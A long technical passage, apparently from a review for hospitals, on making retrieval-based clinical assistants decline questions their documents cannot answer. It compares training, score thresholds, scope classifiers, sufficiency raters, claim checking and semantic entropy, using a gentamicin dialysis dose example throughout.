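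The study also shows that the flag a system returns to mark a declined question can mislead. The reported rate of declining was 0% for both systems that used RAG, although clinicians counted 25 and 28 correct refusals. The software probably turned away out-of-scope questions in a separate step that did not set the flag. A hospital that monitors such a flag would wrongly conclude that its assistant never declines.

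### Training a model to decline

When instructions aren't enough, a team can train the model on examples of declining, though the results are mixed. Training takes more work than rewriting a prompt, and the team has to repeat it when it changes models.

Joren and colleagues trained three versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 questions with retrieved passages. For one version, they kept all the original answers. For the other two, they replaced 400 of the answers with "I don't know", choosing the questions at random for one version and only from those with insufficient context for the other. The table gives the results on two of their question sets, Musique and HotpotQA.

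| Training | Musique: correct | Musique: declined | Musique: wrong | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: declined | HotpotQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Original answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| "I don't know" in a random fifth | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| "I don't know" in a fifth, all with insufficient context | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

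After training on "I don't know" examples, the model declined less often and gave more wrong answers than it had without training. The examples still had a small effect, since the model trained only on original answers never declined.

The choice of examples probably explains much of this. Only 44% of the HotpotQA questions in the source set had sufficient context, so about 1,120 of the 2,000 training questions did not. Even when all 400 replacements came from that group, about 720 examples still taught the model to answer from insufficient context. Joren and colleagues also kept whichever saved version of the model gave the most correct answers, which gives no credit for declining. A hospital that tries this method should use "I don't know" as the training answer for every question with insufficient context, and select the model by testing it on questions with and without sufficient context.

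Training a model on more examples of declining doesn't necessarily make it decline more often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports tests on models that search for information themselves. When the models were trained to imitate examples, they refused 10.9% of questions if 10% of the examples were refusals, and 10.7% if 30% were.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries replies and gets rewards for good ones, had the opposite problem. The table shows the results as the share of unanswerable questions in training rose.

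| Unanswerable questions in training | Refused | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% |

A modest change in the training questions, between 10% and 30%, turned a model that rarely refused into one that refused half the time and lost more than a third of its correct answers. A model can evidently learn to refuse more often without learning which questions to refuse. Thakur and colleagues found the same weakness in their Minecraft test.

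Newer methods therefore reward the steps that lead to a decision. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, pick out the passages that support an answer, and only then answer or decline. Its training examples are collected with several search methods, so the model sees both good and poor results for the kinds of question it will face. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a small model that must first refuse an unanswerable question, then either ask a useful question or name the missing information. Refusing first suits a hospital because a doctor who reads only the first line still learns that there is no answer.

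A hospital should try instructions and separate checks before it considers training. The fine-tuned Mayo models' result of 30 out of 30 does not show that training should come first, because those models also had refusal instructions. A hospital that buys a model already trained to decline should ask for its results on both near-scope and answerable questions.

### Answer, ask or abstain

Some questions lack only a detail that the user knows. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks about redundancy pay. The system retrieves the correct rule and replies that employees qualify after two years of service, but it never finds out that this employee has worked there for only 14 months.

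Baidya proposes three actions. The system answers if it has everything it needs and the documents support a complete answer. It asks if something is missing and the user could supply it. It abstains if nothing the user might add would help. A simple measure of what is missing is

incompleteness = missing details / (known details + missing details)

The question "What dose of gentamicin in kidney failure?" gives the drug and the kidney failure but not whether the patient is on dialysis. One of three details is missing, so the incompleteness is 1/3. It is also 1/3 for "What dose of gentamicin on dialysis?", where the drug and the dialysis are known but the hospital's dosing rule is missing. Because the two values are equal, the system can't use them to choose between asking and abstaining. It should ask about dialysis, because the doctor knows the answer, and abstain when the hospital's rule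 is missing, because the doctor can't supply it.

The system should ask the doctor a question only if at least one possible reply would lead to an answer in the documents. If the hospital had no gentamicin guideline, asking about dialysis would waste the doctor's time, because the system would have to decline whatever the reply.

This choice is difficult for models. Baidya's first system used ordinary RAG with Mistral 7B and an instruction to choose one of the three actions. On 900 questions, 300 for each action, it chose correctly 34% of the time, about the same as random guessing. Better search didn't change this figure, and it raised the hallucination rate from 42.7% to 51.7%. Adding separate checks before the model wrote anything raised correct choices to 38%, but the system still declined only 13.3% of the questions it should have declined.

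Baidya then fine-tuned the model on worked examples, and it correctly declined 58.1%. It was still poor at asking, scoring 32.6 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed and unnecessary questions. It chose correctly for 78.4% of single questions but only 25.6% of questions within a conversation, partly because the prompt had no room for the earlier exchange.

The improvement from training may be smaller than it looks. The prompts in Baidya's data set included a list of missing details that was always empty when the correct action was to answer. The model could therefore learn to check whether the list was empty instead of judging the question. In a hospital, nobody prepares such a list, so the system has to work out what is missing. The trained and untrained systems were also tested on different questions.

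All 5,218 of the trained model's replies had the required format, including those with the wrong decision, so correct formatting is no evidence that the status is right. In one error of the same kind as the gentamicin error, the model was given facts about Iceland's location and nickname and asked about the size of the country's economy. It chose to answer, and the system made up a figure.

Despite the weak results, the scheme is useful for designing replies. To use it, a team must decide in advance which details the assistant may ask for, such as age, weight or dialysis status, and which gaps only a document owner can fill.

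### What to put in the reply

Few studies have examined how people react when an assistant declines, and the two most relevant ones were not done in hospitals. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how often an assistant refused and whether it explained why. Explanations raised average satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare, but brought no such gain when they were frequent. Explaining refusals therefore can't make up for a knowledge base with too many gaps. Seeing refusals also did not significantly change how satisfied people were with hallucinated answers, so a hospital shouldn't count on refusals to make staff more critical of the answers they get.

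Users interviewed in *Learning from AVA* (2026) had more mixed views on being told "I don't know". AVA is an assistant for research on policy and development that answers from a selected collection of documents. One user said "I don't know" was half of the answer they were looking for, because it told them where the evidence stopped. Another said they would go to Google if AVA kept declining. A third compared AVA with a person, who would truthfully say they didn't know and then point to someone who might.

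A nurse who turns to Google for a dose is no longer using the hospital's documents, so a system that declines to answer has to offer a better next step. It should first name what is missing, in the user's own terms, and then give a brief record of the search. Baidya's system distinguishes between topics the documents do not cover and details missing from topics they do cover. A doctor who reads "I found no document on gentamicin" will look in a different place from one who reads "the gentamicin guideline gives no dose for dialysis".

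If the documents answer only part of a question, the reply should include that part. Suppose a doctor asks what dose of gentamicin to give a patient on dialysis and which tube the laboratory needs to measure the level. The laboratory handbook names the tube for all patients. Since the two parts are independent, the assistant can name the tube and decline to give the dose. It should not offer a dose for reduced kidney function as a partial answer, because the doctor asked about dialysis.

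One AVA user suggested replacing "I don't know about this" with "I am still learning about this". A hospital should avoid such wording because, although it sounds friendlier, it suggests that the assistant has part of the answer or will soon learn it, when someone has to write the missing guidance.

The reply should end by naming a person or service that can answer now. "Ask your supervisor" is little help at three in the morning. If the question is about what a guideline means, the reply can name the document's owner, whose name the hospital stores with each document. Urgent questions need an on-call number that changes with the time of day. Software should insert both from a list that somebody maintains. The system could also pass on the question and the search record, so that the pharmacist doesn't have to start again.

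When the documents contain the contacts, quoting them is safer than rewriting them. In a demonstration at Hokkaido, a user reported a finger prick from a used needle and asked what to do first. In about 20 seconds, the system quoted the hospital manual's procedure and contacts word for word.

Patients need simpler language than staff. In the July study by Prabha and colleagues, the RAG version's replies averaged nearly a twelfth-grade reading level, while American medical bodies recommend sixth to eighth grade for patient materials. A decline is the easiest reply to word simply, since the hospital writes most of it in advance and can test it on patients.

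### Sending emergencies to urgent help

A patient may describe an emergency in a question that the documents don't answer. Replying "I did not find this in the documents I searched" would be accurate but could be dangerous. The system should look for signs of an emergency before it searches and, if it finds any, give urgent advice whatever the knowledge base contains. For example, if a patient writes that their arm has suddenly gone numb since their operation, the reply should tell them to call emergency services now. The system should also check questions from staff, but refer them to different contacts. If a nurse reports a tenfold overdose of gentamicin, the reply should direct them to the on-call doctor and the poisons service before it offers any guideline.

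In the graph study, Prabha and colleagues instructed all three systems to direct emergencies to urgent care and to give no routine advice. The two systems that used RAG each did so for 15 of 20 emergencies. Each handled 12 of the 14 most severe cases correctly, but only three of the six that were urgent without being immediately life-threatening, such as infected wounds and persistent vomiting. The two severe cases they missed were a suspected blood clot and a sudden loss of feeling in an arm. With only 20 cases, the true rate is uncertain, but a system that misses around a quarter of emergencies can't be the only safeguard. Whenever the system declines to answer a patient, it should therefore also say when to call emergency services, even if it has detected no emergency.

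## Checking before an answer is written

An instruction to decline leaves the decision to the model that writes the answer. A hospital can also use separate software to decide whether the system should answer. The check that needs the least computation uses the search score. A scope classifier, which uses the wording of the question, needs slightly more. Having a model read the retrieved passages needs the most.

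### A minimum search score

Every search scores the documents it finds, so the system can decline to answer whenever the best score falls below a set minimum. This check needs no extra model and takes almost no time. *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment* describes a system with a minimum similarity of 0.65, which its developers chose using only 15 cases.

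The method fails when a question that the documents don't answer scores higher than one they do answer. In a hypothetical example with invented scores, two doctors ask about gentamicin after the hospital has changed its embedding model.

| Question | Best passage | Score | Does the passage answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What dose of gentamicin should I give a patient on dialysis?" | Dosing table for reduced kidney function | 0.81 | No |
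| "How much gent for someone whose kidneys aren't great?" | The same table | 0.74 | Yes |

The system answers both questions with a minimum score of 0.70 and declines both with a minimum of 0.85. A minimum of 0.78 is worst, because the system then answers the dialysis question and declines the other. The dialysis question scores higher because its wording is closer to the guideline's.

Measurements show the same overlap. *GuidedRAG* (2026) compared the scores of passages retrieved for 540 unanswerable questions with those for a set of answerable ones. With a minimum score of 0.83, most passages for the answerable questions passed, but so did 19–28% of those for the unanswerable questions. A system that needs only one passage above the minimum could let through an even larger share of the unanswerable questions.

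In *The Magnitude Mirage*, Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) tested how well the top score separated successful searches, which found at least one relevant document, from failed ones. They used 11 search methods on 28 datasets. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The top score reached 0.58 to 0.75 on questions that mainly required matching topics, but only 0.52 to 0.61 on questions that required reasoning. A guideline question that depends on an exclusion is probably more like the reasoning questions.

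The difference between the best score and the 25th-best score worked better, with an AUROC of about 0.61 to 0.65 on the reasoning questions. The idea is that a passage with the answer tends to score well above the others, while a failed search returns many passages with similar scores. Suppose the 25th passage scores 0.70 for the dialysis question and 0.55 for the everyday one, which makes the gaps 0.11 and 0.19. With a minimum gap of 0.15, the system correctly declines the dialysis question and answers the everyday one.

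This improvement is modest but takes almost no extra computation. On 1,384 reasoning questions, a RAG system that answered everything was right 63.5% of the time. When it answered only the half with the largest gaps, accuracy rose to 68.8%, compared with 64.5% for the half with the highest top scores. The experiment measured failed searches rather than missing documents, so it doesn't show how well the gap detects questions the documents can't answer, like the one on dialysis. In a hospital where six guidelines repeat the same rule, the gap could be small even though the documents contain the answer.

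Combining several cheap signals doesn't solve the problem either. Baidya proposes multiplying four numbers between 0 and 1:

answerability = best similarity × share of the question's words found × (1 − ambiguity) × (1 − conflict)

The conflict term measures how much the retrieved passages differ in meaning. All four factors could be high for the dialysis question. The words "gentamicin", "dose" and "dialysis" all occur somewhere in the retrieved passages, although no passage gives a gentamicin dose for dialysis. Baidya's system with checks of this kind declined only 13.3% of the questions it should have declined.

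A low minimum score is still useful because it stops questions for which the search finds nothing close. The team has to set the minimum again whenever they change the embedding model, since another model may score the same passages quite differently.

### Is the question within scope?

A scope classifier is a program that learns from examples to sort questions into those the knowledge base is meant to cover and those it is not. It can run before the search starts.

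In the most detailed medical test, from Oxford in September 2025, Shankar and colleagues built scope classifiers for women's health. Clinicians selected guidelines on pregnancy, childbirth and gynaecology. ChatGPT-4o wrote questions from the guidelines, and clinicians checked some of them. The researchers chose 100,000 questions to represent the range of a collection of 2.6 million.

They then used a language model to turn in-scope questions into near-scope ones, keeping each question's structure and purpose but replacing its terms with counterparts from another specialty. For example, "uterus" became "prostate", and CA-125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer, became PSA, a marker for prostate cancer. A medical language model filtered the results. For easier cases, the researchers drew on two public collections, one of medical exam questions across many subjects and one of general reading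 questions.

The main classifier turns a question's embedding into a single number, its energy. Training lowers the energy of in-scope questions and raises that of the others. The part of the training that compares energies can be written, in simplified form, as

penalty = ln(1 + e^(E_in − E_out + m))

where E_in is the energy of an in-scope question, E_out is that of another question, and m is the margin by which they should differ. With m = 1, energies of −2 and 1 give a penalty of 0.13. Energies of 0.5 and 0.2, which are in the wrong order, give 1.54. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce such penalties. In use, the system declines any question whose energy is above a threshold.

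Shankar and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. The first, a softmax classifier, gives the probabilities that the question is in scope and out of scope, which add up to 1. The second, a nearest-neighbour method, measures how close the question is to the five most similar in-scope questions.

| Method | AUROC, near-scope questions | Near-scope questions wrongly accepted | AUROC, easier questions |
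|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.961 | 23.5% | Above 0.98 |
| Softmax | 0.949 or 0.950 | 33.1% or 35.8% | Above 0.98 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.855 | Not stated | Above 0.998 |

AUROC is the chance that the method ranks a random in-scope question above a random out-of-scope one. The middle column shows the false positive rate at 95%, which is the share of near-scope questions the method accepts when its threshold is set to accept about 95% of in-scope questions. The softmax row has two values because the paper's abstract and its detailed results differ slightly.

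An AUROC of 0.961 still allows many errors. If staff ask 900 in-scope and 100 near-scope questions, the energy classifier at this threshold wrongly declines 45 of the in-scope questions and lets through about 24 of the near-scope ones. The softmax classifier lets through 33 to 36 of the near-scope questions. The energy score is an improvement, but neither classifier is reliable enough to be a ward's only safeguard.

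The choice of training examples mattered more than the choice between energy and softmax. In one run without near-scope examples, AUROC on near-scope questions fell to 0.58. Classifiers trained only on near-scope examples accepted almost all of the easier out-of-scope questions, so a hospital that trains a scope classifier needs both kinds of examples.

Swapping terms between specialties also produces near-scope questions that are easier than many a ward will ask. The word "prostate" is a strong clue that a question lies outside women's health. In the dialysis question, the drug, the specialty and the type of request all match the guideline, and only the patient group differs.

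A more basic problem is that the classifier scores only the question, not the retrieved text. If the kidney unit adds a gentamicin protocol for dialysis, the dialysis question becomes answerable, but its energy stays the same until someone retrains the classifier. If the hospital withdraws the protocol, the classifier may keep accepting the question. Shankar and colleagues have not tested the classifier in a complete question-answering system or with clinicians.

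Results can be much worse with real users than with generated questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes scope classifiers for a COVID-19 vaccine chatbot that users of the online forum 4chan had once flooded with hostile messages. The researchers trained one classifier on vaccine questions and generated out-of-scope questions, then tested it on 150 reworded vaccine questions and 150 of the 4chan messages.

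| Method | In-scope questions accepted | 4chan messages caught | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 134 of 150 | 48 of 150 | About 26 millionths of a second |
| GPT-4o | 126 of 150 | 89 of 150 | 3.2 seconds |

The small classifier missed two-thirds of the messages. Some of these misses may have been reasonable, because the researchers found that the knowledge base could answer some of the forum's messages. The classifier is still attractive because it is fast and, once the embedding exists, can run on every question with almost no extra computation.

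A scope classifier can also do harm if it decides where to search. *Qwen Goes Brrr* (2026) describes a competition entry that first assigned each question to a subject and then searched only the documents on that subject. The entry ranked first when there were two known subjects, but fell to fifth when the final test added a third. In a hospital, such a classifier could send a question about antibiotics after surgery only to the surgical documents when the answer is in the infection guideline. A hospital should therefore use a scope classifier only to turn away questions that are plainly out of scope, such as one about car insurance, and decide whether to answer the rest by checking the retrieved text.

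### Does the retrieved text contain the answer?

A sufficiency rater is a language model that receives the question and the retrieved passages and judges whether the context is sufficient.

Joren and colleagues published the prompt for theirs. It tells the model to work in four steps:

1. List the smaller questions that someone would have to settle to judge the context, including any hidden assumptions and calculations.
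2. Answer each of them.
3. Explain the overall judgment.
4. Give a label, 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient.

For the dialysis question, the list might include "Which patients does the dosing table cover?" and "Does any passage give a gentamicin dose for patients on dialysis?" These questions make the model less likely to accept the table merely because it is about the right drug.

The prompt also contains one worked example. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled 93.0% of the 115 test cases correctly with the example and 87.0% without it. The researchers had made the cases difficult by adding closely related text, which often named the person or thing the question was about but did not contain the answer.

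The rater's 93% accuracy corresponds to eight errors. The other accuracy figures imply that it labelled four of just over 50 insufficient contexts as sufficient, or about one in 13. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be twice as high. The cases came from general question sets, so a hospital can't assume the same accuracy for guidelines.

A smaller rater, FLAMe, reached 87.8%. It can process only a limited amount of text, so Joren and colleagues split the context into 1,600-token pieces and counted the whole context as sufficient if any single piece was. With a guideline, this could repeat the earlier chunking error if one piece contains the gentamicin table and another contains the line that excludes dialysis. The FLAMe prompt printed in the paper swaps the descriptions of "sufficient" and "insufficient", so it needs correcting before reuse.

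### Why the label alone loses correct answers

The simplest rule is to decline whenever the rater finds the context insufficient. But Joren and colleagues' models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, and this rule would discard those answers too.

The loss was smaller on the difficult cases that people had labelled by hand. Of these, 52 had insufficient context.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
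|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 26 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 28 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 32 | 8 |

Declining all 52 questions would have lost Gemini five correct answers and prevented 21 wrong ones, while GPT-4o would have lost 12 correct answers and avoided eight wrong ones. Whether the rule is worth using therefore depends on the model and on how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one.

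To keep more of the correct answers, Joren and colleagues combine the label with the model's confidence in its own answer, a method they call selective generation.

1. The model drafts an answer, which the user doesn't see yet, and estimates the probability that it is correct. For commercial models, the prompt asks for the two most likely answers with a probability for each, and software keeps the more probable one. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers and had the model judge repeatedly whether they were right.
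2. The rater labels the context as sufficient or insufficient.
3. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to past questions with known answers, turns the two signals into one probability.
4. The system shows the draft if that probability is above a threshold, and otherwise declines.

Suppose the fitted formula is

z = −3 + 4 × confidence + 1.5 × label, and chance that the draft is right = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

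With a threshold of 0.65, it treats three invented cases like this:

| Context | Model's confidence | Chance of being right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 0.60 | 0.71 | Answer |
| Insufficient | 0.60 | 0.35 | Decline |
| Insufficient | 0.95 | 0.69 | Answer |

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, and usually raises selective accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. Adding the label raised selective accuracy by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with using confidence alone. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma 27B on one dataset when the model answered only the questions it was most likely to get right. On another dataset, where Gemma answered only 18.4% of questions correctly, the fitted formula gave the label no weight and there was no gain.

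The last case in the table is a problem for a hospital. A model that learned dialysis doses from textbooks may be 95% confident, so the formula would release a dose that the hospital's documents don't contain. For questions about doses and local procedures, the system should decline whenever the context is labeled insufficient, whatever the confidence score. It should use the score only to catch doubtful drafts when the context is labeled sufficient.

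The rater also labelled about four of just over 60 sufficient contexts as insufficient, and under this stricter rule each of these errors would cause a false refusal.

### Newer sufficiency checks

Newer methods check faster, but are not clearly better at the cases that matter most in a hospital. Chen and colleagues introduced RINSE in September 2026. It adds up three scores: how well the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model classifies the passages together as sufficient. On one graphics processor it typically takes 36.5 milliseconds, though the slowest 5% of cases take more than 600.

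The researchers gave each method two versions of a case, one with sufficient evidence and one without, and counted how often it ranked the sufficient version higher. RINSE ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time on average across six datasets. GPT-6 Luna with Joren and colleagues' prompt reached 78.4%. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. Luna gave only yes-or-no labels, so both versions often got the same label, which counted as half a point.

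The result on SQuAD 2.0 is more relevant to near-scope questions. Its unanswerable questions were written by people about a specific passage, so the wording fits the text but the answer is missing. Luna reached 79.9% on this dataset and RINSE only 68.4%. The same dataset shows why a test with unrelated questions is misleading. Counting how many of a question's words occurred in the passage identified the answerable question 99.3% of the time when the other question was unrelated, but only 57.3% when someone had written the other question about that passage.

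Chen and colleagues also placed RINSE in front of 12 models as a gate. On average, the models then answered 51.1% of questions with insufficient evidence, down from 63.6%, and 78.3% of those with sufficient evidence, down from 86.1%. The gate therefore blocked about a fifth of the unsupported answers and about one in eleven of the supported ones. For a hospital, a slower check with a large model seems better, as long as staff can wait a few seconds.

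A yes-or-no label is also too coarse for some medical questions. Rayeed and colleagues found that models guessed a specific disease when the passage named only its family. Filtering by confidence, using a model with 14 billion parameters or telling the model to abstain did not stop the guessing. Such a passage is accurate and relevant, so a rater could easily accept it. A third label for "covers only a broader or similar case" would let the system search for the specific disease or patient group before declining.

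A similar problem arises when the documents answer only some parts of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) addresses such questions and describes the Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark, which grades evidence on five levels instead of two. In a hospital, the simplest solution is to have the rater label each part of the question separately. In the earlier question about the gentamicin dose on dialysis and the right blood tube, the dose gets a 0 and the tube gets a 1.

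### Searching again before declining

A context may be insufficient only because the search missed the answer. Joren and colleagues suggest using their rater after each search to decide whether to answer or retrieve more, though they did not test this. If a document could contain the missing fact, the system should search for that fact specifically.

*SEMA-RAG* (2026) applies this to medical questions. After each search, a model judges whether the evidence collected so far is enough. If it isn't, the model lists the missing conditions or reasoning steps and writes new queries aimed at them.

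The Minecraft tests by Thakur and colleagues showed that searching repeatedly without a reliable check is risky. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, measured how much a check helps. They took questions that need several facts and made an unanswerable copy of each by deleting from the collection passages that stated a necessary fact. They also searched for other passages that stated the same fact. The table shows the results on two datasets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, rounded to whole percentages.

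| System | 2Wiki: unanswerable questions answered | 2Wiki: answerable questions correct | MuSiQue: unanswerable questions answered | MuSiQue: answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repeated search | 83% | 47% | 67% | 32% |
| Search-R1, a model trained to search | 90% | 67% | 82% | 46% |
| Search-R1 with a sufficiency rater | 5% | 61% | 9% | 33% |
| CERTIFY | 8% | 66% | 8% | 28% |

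Adding a rater based on Gemini 2.5 Flash to Search-R1 nearly eliminated answers to unanswerable questions. It also reduced the number of correct answers, slightly on the first dataset and by more than a quarter on the second. Although the questions were general ones from Wikipedia and the answering models were small, the size of the effect is a strong reason to check the evidence after the last search and before showing any answer.

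In CERTIFY, Zhang and Sun's own method, a language model first splits the question into single facts, and the system searches for each one separately. A model decides whether each passage states the fact, and ordinary program code then checks whether the facts found are enough to produce the answer. If a doctor asks whether gentamicin or vancomycin needs longer intervals between doses on dialysis, the system needs both intervals. A model asked for one overall judgment might accept a context that names both drugs but gives only one interval, whereas CERTIFY would decline and report which interval is missing.

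Knowing which fact is missing is useful for writing the reply. In the cases where Zhang and Sun could check it, CERTIFY identified the deleted fact 87.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for a random choice among the facts needed. However, it needs 17 to 22 model calls per question, compared with three for plain repeated search. A hospital could reserve it for questions with several parts and use a single rater for the rest.

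Most of CERTIFY's mistakes came from passages about the wrong thing, often one with a similar name. Zhang and Sun therefore added a check that accepts a passage only if its title names the subject of the question or, when it doesn't, if a model confirms the match. On the first dataset, this reduced the share of unanswerable questions the system tried to answer, from 20.6% to 8.2%. In the gentamicin case, such a check could reject the rule about giving vancomycin after dialysis. It would work best if every chunk's title named the drug, because a chunk headed only "Dosing on dialysis" could be about either drug.

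## Checking the draft answer against its sources

A model can still misread a passage that contains the answer, and a check made before the model writes its draft can't catch that mistake. Software can hold the draft back for a few seconds and compare it with the passages it cites.

### Checking claim by claim

A typical check has four steps.

1. A model splits the draft into claims, single statements that can each be true or false.
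2. Software finds the passage that the draft cites for each claim, and rejects any citation that matches no retrieved passage.
3. A second model compares each claim with its passage and labels it supported, contradicted or neither.
4. Software keeps the supported claims. It removes the others, asks the first model to rewrite them, or declines.

Suppose the gentamicin assistant has drafted this reply: "For a patient on dialysis, give the lowest dose in the gentamicin table [1]. Measure the level before the second dose [2]. Gentamicin can damage hearing [3]." All three citations refer to the guideline for normal and reduced kidney function.

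| Claim | What the cited passage covers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A patient on dialysis should get the lowest dose in the table | Doses in reduced kidney function | Neither |
| A patient on dialysis needs a level before the second dose | The timing of the level, in a guideline that leaves out dialysis | Neither |
| Gentamicin can damage hearing | The same statement | Supported |

The result depends on how the model splits the draft into claims. If it shortens the first claim to "give the lowest dose in the table", the claim no longer mentions the patient group, and the passage seems to support it. Each claim therefore has to include the drug, the patient group and the situation, even if the draft mentions them only once.

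The label "neither" matters most here. The guideline contains nothing on dialysis, so it doesn't contradict a dialysis dose, and a checker that acts only on contradictions would release the dose. The system in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* works this way, rewriting contradicted claims and leaving unverifiable ones unchanged. A hospital assistant should treat a claim as failed if it is labeled either "neither" or contradicted.

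The right way to handle a failed claim depends on its role in the answer. If it is an extra detail, software can delete it. If the passage gives the correct version, such as a different number, the model can rewrite it. If the failed claim is what the user asked for, the system should decline. Deleting the first two claims above, for example, would leave the doctor with a true sentence about hearing but no dose. Software can also score the whole draft and refuse when the score is low, as a Belgian hospital system does, but a long reply can score well despite containing one wrong dose.

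### How often the checker is wrong

The cardiology study is unusually informative because its researchers also reviewed the checking model's work. They wrote 160 questions on four European heart guidelines. GPT-5.4 drafted each answer without any documents, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared every claim with five retrieved passages. Across 1,920 runs, GPT-4.1-mini flagged claims as contradicted 606 times. The researchers audited every flag, and a hospital doctor confirmed the real errors.

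| Result of the audit | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | 284 | 47% |
| Correct claim that the checker misjudged | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| Matches a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

A hospital would want to stop the last two groups as well, since its assistant has to follow the version in force. That still leaves 39% false alarms, so a system that declined at every flag would withhold many good answers.

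Rewriting flagged claims introduced new errors. Of 75 distinct claims that were correct but flagged by mistake, 15 became wrong when the model "corrected" them. The researchers found 49 real errors in claims still flagged at the end, and the correction step had introduced 17 of them. Deleting a doubtful claim is safer than rewriting it, because a deletion can't add a wrong dose to the answer.

The study reports that only 1.7% of final answers contained a real error, but this figure counts only claims the checker was still flagging. To find errors the checker had missed, the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the labels. The researchers estimated from this review that 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims, or about 450, were wrong. That is about one wrong claim for every four of the 1,920 answers, though the sample was so small that the true figure could be as low as one in 20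 or as high as one in two. All five errors the doctor found were small discrepancies, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 instead of 170. Two of them widened or narrowed the range of patients or readings to which a rule applied, much like the gentamicin error.

A second checker helps somewhat. When GPT-5.4 checked the same flags, it confirmed 234 of the 284 real errors and 113 of the 235 false alarms. Requiring both models to flag a claim would about halve the false alarms but let through 50 real errors. Disagreement between the models is probably more useful for choosing which claims people should review. Of 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed, three were wrong, compared with two of the other 89 in the doctor's sample.

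The model wrote these drafts from its training alone, so the rates will differ for a system that writes from retrieved text. Drafts from such a system should contain fewer contradictions, but perhaps more answers based on passages that only nearly match the question, which are harder for a checker to recognise.

A claim can also match its passage and still be clinically wrong. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the false claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. A text checker gave this claim a 93% chance of being supported because the retrieved passages didn't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness linked to aspirin in children. *MedRAGChecker* therefore also checks the claim against a knowledge graph of drugs and diseases, and the combined score fell to 18%.

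The second source has to be fairly complete. Adding a graph that covered 62.7% of the term pairs in the claims raised the share of one model's claims labelled as contradicted from 14.6% to 27.3%, partly because of false alarms. A graph that covered 94.2% avoided this. Even with the better method, human judges agreed with only 69.8% of the verdicts the graph had changed. A general graph also contains no local hospital rules, so it could supplement the comparison with the hospital's documents but not replace it.

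### Agreement across repeated answers

Another check, which needs no source text, is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another attempt could easily have produced a different one.

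1. Sample. The model answers the question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group. A model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "give it every 24 hours" and "give it once a day" belong together.
3. Measure. Software computes the semantic entropy, a number that grows as the answers spread over more groups.

In the simplest version, with p₁, p₂ and so on as the share of answers in each group,

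semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here are three invented results for the dialysis question.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Five give dose A, three give dose B, two decline | 1.03 |
| Nine give dose A, one declines | 0.33 |
| All ten give dose A | 0 |

If the system declines whenever the entropy is above 0.5, it declines only in the first case. That works well if dose A is right. If dose A is the lowest dose in the table for reduced kidney function, the system releases a wrong dose in the other two cases, and in the last one the wrong dose has the best possible score.

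In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) tested the method on more than 1,600 questions from British specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology. GPT-4o answered each question ten times, without documents, and was right about half the time. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the model's wording is by its own probabilities, reached 0.62.

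Semantic entropy reached 0.97 on 105 questions that specialists graded, but this figure needs caution. The grouping by meaning was fully correct for only 30% of those questions. The result also evidently depends on how a group is graded. When all ten answers fell into one group, the specialists rated the group's meaning correct 90% of the time, but its most probable answer correct only 57% of the time. The 0.76 comes from far more questions and is a better guide, although it relies on automatic grading, which the researchers think understates the method's performance.

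Even by the more favourable grading, about one in ten of the unanimous answers was wrong. A model can be consistently wrong because its training data repeated a mistake, or because it makes the same faulty inference each time. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method cannot detect such errors. On questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of only 0.58.

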